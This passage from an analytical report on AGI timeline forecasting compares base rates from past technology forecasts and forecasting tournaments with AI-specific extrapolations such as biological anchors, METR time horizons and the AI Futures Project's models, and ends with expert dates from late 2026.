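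The solutions also aren't independent. At the old rate, it would be extremely unlikely for thirty-two mathematicians to succeed by chance in the same half-year. The solutions were closer to a single event, in which a new way of doing mathematics arrived and affected many problems at once. Centuries of data on how long conjectures stood gave no indication that this would happen, because they recorded how fast people work.

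Davidson's 1/300 estimate barely depends on this reference class, which he trusted least, and would be just as reasonable without it. If the class is updated instead, the result depends on a judgement about when the relevant period began. If 32% of problems are solved in six months, the yearly rate is about 54%. Using that as the first-year chance of AGI and counting all 70 years since 1956 as failures gives a 12% chance by 2036. If the new methods make the old failures irrelevant and the count restarts now, the chance is 92%.

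The wave of solutions makes more sense as evidence about AI than as a new fact about conjectures. Davidson intended his result as a starting point for readers to update with such evidence. Suppose someone starts from his 4.6% and thinks this wave was five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds rise from about 0.05 to 0.24, and the probability rises to 19%. If the wave was ten times as likely, the probability rises to 33%. Both multipliers are guesses. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so AI could succeed there long before it can do all other cognitive work.

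The change could also affect the reference class on which Davidson relies most. His method assumes a constant chance of success per trial, a simplification he defends because models with several steps gave answers within a factor of two of his own after the first few decades. But his comparison didn't cover a jump as large as the roughly hundredfold rise in the solution rate in mathematics. If AI begins to shorten research in medicine or engineering as it has in mathematics, a median of 75 years for ambitious goals will describe only how long they took when people did all the work.

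## Two sets of forecasts across many technologies, from 1967 and 2022

Davidson wanted to know how his method would have done on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter. A list from 1967 allows a cruder test of how reliable such expectations are. In their book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Kahn, a nuclear strategist, had co-founded the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and the book collected five years of the institute's work on the future.

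After the deadline, eight experts from industry and universities independently rated every forecast for Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). A rating of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain mistake, and 5 "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this standard.

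The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. It gave its four worst ratings to human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

The nine fields in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* include aerospace, materials, health, defence and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than about half in any other field. If each field had about 11 forecasts, the other eight averaged roughly 40% accuracy.

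With only eleven forecasts, computing's success rate could be luck. If every item on the list had the same 45% chance of success, the chance that at least one of nine fields of this size would do this well is about one in eight. But computing is the field most people would have picked beforehand, and the chance that any single field would do this well is only about 1.5%.

### Steady trends, or just fast ones

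Albright attributes the gap to trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. Computers and communications had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and he advises today's forecasters to look for technologies with similar trends.

If he is right, the list is evidence for treating fields separately, because the computing trend helped with forecasts about computers but not with those about hibernation. Someone who pooled all the fields and gave each forecast a 45% chance would have been much too pessimistic about computers and slightly too optimistic about nearly everything else.

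But other fields also had impressive trends in the 1960s. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who projected the progress of the time in new materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and that the Hudson Institute made such projections. In 1967, a steady trend was therefore not enough to identify the field where forecasts would work. By 2002, it was much easier to see that computing was the field whose trend had continued.

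Kay adds that electronics was the one area where such a projection would have been too low. This suggests that the 80% may reflect unexpectedly fast progress rather than accurate forecasting. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 is correct whether it happens in 1970 or 1999, so forecasters score well in a field that moves faster than they expect. Suppose they expect ten inventions in each of two fields to arrive in 1990. If all ten arrive in 1975 in the first field and in 2005 in the second, the forecasters are 15 years out every time, but they score 100% in the first field and 0% in the second. Kahn and Wiener's record in computing shows that they weren't too optimistic about it, but not that they foresaw its pace.

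Some of the failures had little to do with engineering. Kay notes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, but customers didn't want them. Such failures matter less for AI timelines, which are about capability.

The list could also supply a base rate for AGI. Of the innovations that well-informed people called very likely within 33 years, 45% arrived on time, or 80% if only computing counts. The higher figure may not suit AGI, even though AGI is a computing technology, because the top-rated computing forecasts mostly needed machines that already existed in 1967 to become cheaper and more widespread, whereas AGI still has to be invented.

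### The same list can score 45% or 74%

Albright's scale combines whether an innovation happened with how impressive it was to predict. A forecast fails if seven judges rate it 2 and the eighth rates it 3, because the average is 2.125. It passes if four judges say "Bingo" and four say "not yet", because the average is exactly 2, even though half the panel thinks the innovation hasn't happened.

Vague wording makes this worse. The judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which could mean almost anything. The futurist Andy Hines, surprised by the low score, graded the same 100 forecasts himself. He found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close, so counting near misses would raise his score to 74%.

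Larger studies use different rules again, so their scores are hard to compare. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A ten-year forecast therefore failed if the event came more than three years early or late. By this standard, 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. This is a much better test for AI timelines because it measures whether forecasters got the date right.

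Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer, and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them. Overall accuracy was high. A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, and the scientists could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti also dropped the vaguest statements and removed caveats from the rest, so "X may be possible if the research succeeds" became "X will be available". Hedged forecasts were therefore scored as if they had been confident, which increased both the credit for being right and the penalty for being wrong.

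The forecasts' accuracy differed strongly between information technologies and technologies meant to have physical effects, such as weapons. This difference, found in an independent set of forecasts, is a second reason not to apply one success rate to every field.

Like Kurzweil's grades, these scores lack a baseline. Muehlhauser finds it hard to tell how good 45% is, because nobody in 1967 asked a panel of experts how likely each of the 100 innovations was.

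He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. They also published a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning a chance between 17% and 83%. Each of the 100 innovations on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely to them. These numbers are hard to read as anything other than predictions, although Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future.

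### Are futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, draws a more favorable conclusion from the same 45%. He thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence, and that a reader can discount the confidence without discarding the prediction. This works for a list of inventions but is less reassuring for AI timelines, because they consist of probabilities.

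Karnofsky wanted to examine people who hadn't become famous by being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and excluded their fiction. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions it found. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with the last column showing how the scores change under a stricter rule:

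| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score leaving those out | Score counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls the three collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He argues that because they were mostly making casual guesses, today's much more careful forecasts of advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously. He had a stake in the answer, because he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose staff had written several of those forecasts, including Davidson's.

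Luu is much harsher. Among the futurists on a Wikipedia list whose predictions were concrete enough to score, Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu blames a habit of applying one big idea, very often exponential growth, to every subject. In 1998 Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people had little reason to want ten lines, especially once they had mobile phones. In his 1970 book *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel from runners to trains to spacecraft, shortly before that trend stopped.

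Luu also objects to Arb's grading. One passage marked "unambiguously right" is a series of questions about whether computers might spoil professional sport, which could hardly have turned out wrong. Others are predictions only that something "may well" happen. Luu also argues that near misses should count as misses.

Luu's method has problems in the other direction. A single strict grader decided what counted, and gave an invention that arrived a year late the same mark as one that never arrived. Luu chose the more successful forecasters in the comparison from memory, which Luu admits could introduce bias. They included the programmer Steve Yegge (about 50% on nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years) and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. Their deep knowledge of their own industry may well be why they did better, but they were also predicting things much closer to their own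 work.

Most of the dispute is therefore about how to count. In the table, how near misses are treated changes the results for these writers by only four to nine percentage points, so the larger differences must come from which people each side chose and which statements it accepted as predictions.

Arb's data offers a rough check on whether trends helped. Its graders gave the top two difficulty ratings to predictions that went beyond the trend of the time, were oddly detailed, or had no trend behind them. Among predictions with a clear result, 25 of the 62 difficult ones came true (40%), compared with 146 of the 327 others (45%). Without Heinlein, who got one of his 17 difficult predictions right, the difficult ones came true more often than the others. This is evidence against following trends being the main reason long-range forecasts succeed, but it is weak because the graders assigned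 the difficulty ratings in hindsight.

Even when grading is fair, fame biases the record of past forecasts. In 2014 newspapers celebrated a set of predictions that Asimov had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no quantitative assessment behind the praise. Luu describes how easily a futurist can earn such a reputation, since someone who makes 500 predictions with 4% accuracy has 20 successes to quote. Grading a complete list, as Albright did, avoids counting only the famous successes, but the sample still favors famous forecasters because the lists that people grade decades later are mostly those that became well known.

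### The tournament of 2022

A forecasting tournament avoids most of these problems by setting its questions, dates and judging rules in advance. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The participants made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's view of the long-run dangers.

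The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives these figures for six of them:

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
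|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH | Higher than expected | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance |
| AI score on MMLU | Higher than expected | 7.2% chance | 25% chance |
| AI score on QuALITY | Higher than expected | 20.1% chance | 43.5% chance |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
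| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

For the AI questions, the percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

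The four results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models raised all the scores together. But a similar surprise had happened before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. It reports that superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

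In climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen cost 1.7 times the superforecasters' median forecast and more than twice the experts'. Direct air capture removed 1/32 of the carbon dioxide that superforecasters expected and 1/60 of what experts expected.

These opposite errors are a problem for anyone who wants to correct AI forecasts with a general lesson about technology. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had noticed that people kept underestimating AI, concluded that they underestimate technology in general, and predicted faster progress in every field. The AI forecasts would have improved, but the two climate forecasts would have become worse. Averaging the errors across fields would also have been misleading, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and make forecasters seem well calibrated.

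Even within energy, a single correction would not suit every forecast. In the comparison of expert and model forecasts of energy costs, the experts were mostly too pessimistic. But hydrogen from renewable power and direct air capture were both at an early stage in 2022, and young industries can easily plan more than they build.

### Trend lines against judgement

Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

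However, two mechanical rules did at least as well as the typical participant, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended each question's current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than an individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the questions. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts little change does well on such questions. The result is weaker evidence about how well a trend line would predict a sudden advance in AI, but it is consistent with Fye and colleagues' finding that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Of the nine forecast features they examined, only the method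 and the length of the forecast period made a statistically significant difference.

The trend rule in the tournament extended the past record of the quantity being forecast, without borrowing a trend from any other technology. Its success therefore supports extrapolation but not pooling. Kahn and Wiener's list counts as judgement rather than extrapolation, because even where they had trends in mind, they decided for themselves which inventions would follow.

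The institute's summary reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. That doesn't show whether the people who were good at AI questions were also good at energy questions. The superforecasters' results partly answer whether skill carries over between fields, since they had earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics. Their skill carried over well enough to match the specialists on the whole set of questions, but they were further off than the specialists on AI.

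This affects how much weight their AI timelines should get. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The two groups are about equally reliable across all the resolved questions, so a forecaster who pools the fields might average the two numbers to get 5%.

The AI questions alone, by contrast, favor the experts. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI results gives a figure about 65 times higher for the experts, assuming the results are independent. If they were a single surprise, the ratio for the olympiad question alone, about 4, is a better guide. With equal starting weight on both groups, these ratios raise the experts' weight to between 79% and 98%, and the forecast from 5% to between 7% and 9%. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four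 questions, so the true chance may be higher still.

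## Forecasts built only from trends within AI

Some forecasts leave out technologies such as solar panels and DNA sequencers and extrapolate only trends within AI, such as the computation that goes into AI systems or how well they do at tasks with known human completion times. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model was the most influential forecast based on computation. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a median date of around 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

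### Biological anchors

The model compares two amounts of computation, both counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. One is the amount needed to train transformative AI. The other is the amount available to a leading AI project in a given year, with better algorithms counted as if they were extra computation:

effective compute = spending × FLOPs per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Nobody knew the requirement for transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Most started from the computation in a human brain, and one started from all the computation in animal brains during evolution.

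The model therefore draws on more than AI data. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the model's inputs with later developments.

| Input | Cotra's evidence | From AI? | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed | Brains and evolution | No | Plausible so far |
| Spending | Growth of AI training runs, planned data centres | Yes | Close |
| Price of computation | Trend in computing hardware | No, but AI depends on it | Close |
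| Algorithmic efficiency | Image classifiers, with other software as a check | Mostly | Far too slow |

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to AGI as about twelve factors of ten. Covering that distance takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or nearly 22 years, at 3.6-fold growth and under 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

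Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed that they would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. In her main source, the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months. She also looked outside AI. The time that commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years, and a study of six fields, mostly unrelated to machine learning, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative system than on narrow problems, and her 30% a year means halving about every 32 months, compared with every seven or eight months at the actual rate.

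The evidence from other software didn't correct the forecast, because every trend Cotra consulted was slower than actual progress. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier had become easy. Neither the image classifier trend nor the optimisation software trend measured progress at the frontier of AI, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

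The strange-looking biology mattered much less. Keeping only the guess based on a human brain that plans over hours or days barely changes the result, since the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel. Cotra had also warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. The bigger fault was her narrow range, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out at the time that the model should have used distributions for uncertain growth rates instead of single values. Cost records for other technologies could have helped set those distributions.

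### Measuring AI in human working time

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate what AI systems do instead of what they cost to train. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

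P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the system succeeds half the time), and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system that completes half of eight-hour tasks completes 80% of two-hour tasks.

Unlike a test score, the time horizon has no maximum. In its first paper on the measure, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Data from 2024 onwards suggested a doubling time of three and a half months, but covered only a few systems. A year later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that new systems were still on the faster trend. In it, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5. Newsroom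 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months.

The difference has a large effect on forecast dates. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings, which take more than four years at the original rate and two and a half at the newer one.

The measure is getting harder to maintain. METR has to pay skilled people to do each task, which costs more as tasks get longer. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that more skilled people also seem to have done the longer tasks, and that a quirk of the curve fitting can make a system's horizon fall when the system improves at some tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

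### Do different skills improve at the same rate?

METR tried a form of pooling within AI in July 2025, when it estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science, driving, and operating a computer through its screen. The horizons differed by more than a factor of 100. Systems could handle many reasoning and coding tasks that take people an hour or more, but could operate a computer through its screen only for tasks that take people about two minutes. The growth rates were much more similar, with most horizons doubling every two to six months. An exception was Tesla's self-driving software, whose horizon doubled roughly every 20 months.

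This supports pooling the slopes of screen-based skills while estimating each level separately. If two skills double every four months, and one stands at two minutes and the other at an hour, the weaker skill is 4.9 doublings behind, or about 20 months. Applying the same slope to driving would be a serious mistake, even though driving software is also AI. So a forecaster who stays within one technology still has to choose a reference class.

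A computer can usually check the answers on the nine benchmarks, so developers can train systems on similar tasks by rewarding success, a method called reinforcement learning. This may explain why the benchmarks have similar slopes. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AGI, as this report defines it, must also do work that requires judgement, and nobody yet has a long trend for such work.

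### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, used the time-horizon trend to forecast dates. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) first forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, which it defines as an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The forecaster guesses what time horizon such a system needs, then extends METR's trend, as a function of effective compute, until it reaches that horizon. The model then adjusts the pace of progress for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for the help AI gives its own developers.

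The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. From there, the model simulates how fast AI improves itself. The simulation runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a probability distribution.

The group's "best guess" is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Results from other fields support this, including the tournament in which a simple trend rule did as well as the typical forecaster. But the AI Futures Model is only partly extrapolation, since many of its inputs are intuitive estimates. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the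 forecast date about six months earlier.

In December 2025 both forecasters also adjusted the model's dates by hand. Kokotajlo added a year and Lifland about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes they hadn't found. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. This two-year change within eight months reflects new evidence, but it also shows that a short trend constrains the date only loosely.

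By August the group had two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates revenue from AI. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's figures were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 21 months

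That gives a forecast of May 2028. Its weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. With the same target and doubling time, an uplift of 1.1 gives October 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The methods are less independent than they look, because better AI systems raise time horizons, uplift and revenue together.

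The revenue method extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies. At the end of 2025, that revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Taking those sectors into account would have given a later date, but the group gives the method some weight anyway because AI could in principle do every kind of work and so may be an exception.

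### Six curves through the same points

The most detailed criticism of this approach concerns an earlier model that the group published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent that year. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected especially to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, showed that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

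4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting point has little effect on the forecast. Suppose the target is a task that takes ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. The curve reaches it in about 37 months if it starts from 15-minute tasks and about 41 months if it starts from 15-second tasks. With steady doubling, the lower starting point would delay the forecast date by more than two years.

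titotal then drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. The table gives the dates at which they reach two thresholds for a superhuman coder that the model's forecasters had used.

| Curve | Reaches tasks of 1.5 months | Reaches tasks of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, one forecaster's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
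| Recent fast trend continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Long-run trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The point was that a few years of data can't distinguish between them, so the choice of curve does most of the work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that many curves fit the data, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the errors found by titotal and another critic were corrected. They replied that people have to plan around some view of the future, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. They also kept the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a trend can reach infinity in finite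 time only if its doublings speed up.

That argument makes it reasonable to expect the curve to bend at some point if such an AI is coming. It doesn't show when the bend would start or how sharp it would be, and the forecast date depends on both. In Kokotajlo's version of the December 2025 model, replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years.

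Events have since ruled out the extremes of titotal's table. In August 2026 the group's earliest median for an Automated Coder was still more than a year away, so the two steepest curves were too steep. Progress has not levelled off either, and a fitted plateau would have been weak evidence that it would, because such fits often come out too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measured progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But most forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and that his own extrapolations were also too slow.

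### Borrowing an error bar

Data from other technologies should be most useful when a trend is short and disputed. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had five years of data on time horizons, with a doubling time of seven months. Extending that trend gives 11-fold growth over the next two years. Farmer and Lafond's line for costs implies a volatility of about 0.9 for something improving this quickly, and their error formula then gives a one-standard-error range of 2.3-fold to 50-fold. Doubling every four months would produce 64-fold growth, slightly above that range. About one forecast in eight should be too low by at least the ratio of 64 to 11.

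A forecaster who took an error bar from other technologies would have found the faster trend only mildly surprising, while one who used only the straight line would have seen a dramatic break. But that error bar gives a range so wide that almost any outcome would fit. Even the seven-month trend is faster than any in the cost records, so applying their volatility figure to AI is itself an extrapolation.

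Other technologies are less helpful for predicting whether a period of fast progress will last. titotal notes that Moore's law had many temporary periods of unusually fast or slow growth. In Farmer and Lafond's fitted model, about 45% of one year's extra progress carries over to the next year and none after that. If AI had followed this pattern after a fast 2024, the doubling time would have lengthened to about five months in 2025 and returned to seven in 2026, but it stayed near four.

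Kokotajlo also had an AI-specific reason to expect a slowdown. He thought that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and couldn't keep expanding it at that rate. By April 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). It fitted several curves to older data and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting, the kind of test that titotal had asked for. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

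It would help to know how often technologies that doubled their rate of improvement for two years kept the higher rate. The cost database could show how often this happened, but Farmer and Lafond's model can't, because it assigns each technology a single underlying rate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The latest evidence suggests that AI's rate of improvement is rising again, partly because of AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

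The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but calls this a guess. It is more confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation.

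Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, it looks like a continuing acceleration.

The finding surprised people who had modelled this process. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Several simple extrapolations gave dates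 from July 2027 to mid-2028, but they share much of the same Anthropic data, so they can easily be wrong together.

### Is AI the same kind of thing as milk and memory chips?

Few technologies in the historical records speed up their own development this way. Solar panels, for example, don't help design better solar panels. Computers do help engineers design better computers, but people remained the scarce input, and sustaining Moore's law took more and more of them. If AI systems can do the research, the number of researchers can grow as the technology improves. A constant rate of improvement is then the wrong model, and the persistence of AI's fast trend is some evidence that this model is already wrong.

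There are also good reasons to keep AI in the class. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and those computers depend on chip factories and power stations that improve at ordinary rates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into steps: better AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's result is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Speed has already doubled without computing becoming a serious bottleneck, which counts against the most pessimistic views, but a shortage of computing could still slow progress later.

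The measured speed-up also comes mostly from one company and from tasks with clear answers. Other technologies have had years of fast progress, and enthusiasts have often believed that the usual pattern did not apply to theirs.

The choice matters more the further ahead one looks. Over the next three years, AI would make three years' worth of progress at the old pace if it fell back to that pace, six if it stayed twice as fast, and 14 (2 + 4 + 8) if the pace were double next year and then doubled every year. Cost records can help estimate how wide the range should be around the first two cases, but they contain hardly any examples of the third.

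### Expert dates in late 2026

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines this as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His view has been unusually stable. Around 2000, he compared the growth of computing with the operations in a human brain, as Kurzweil did, and also predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

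Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a more demanding definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that he expects such a system within two to three years. His remark "I'm updating nearer and nearer" suggests that his forecast is more a judgement about recent progress than a calculation. He has proposed a test in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 tries to derive general relativity.

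Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason for caution. But Todd found in his comparison that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

These dates are far earlier than base rates from other fields suggest. Davidson's prior, updated to the end of 2025, gave AGI a 4.6% chance by 2036. Raising that to 65% would take evidence about 39 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, and reaching 65% for a date before 2028 would take even stronger evidence. Some of the gap exists because Legg's minimal version is easier to reach than Davidson's AGI, but the rest has to come from evidence about AI itself.

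Many other forecasters have moved their dates since METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also notes that there are many sceptics. Much of the new agreement is a response to the same partly redacted study of one company, so it is weaker confirmation than the same number of independent forecasts would be.
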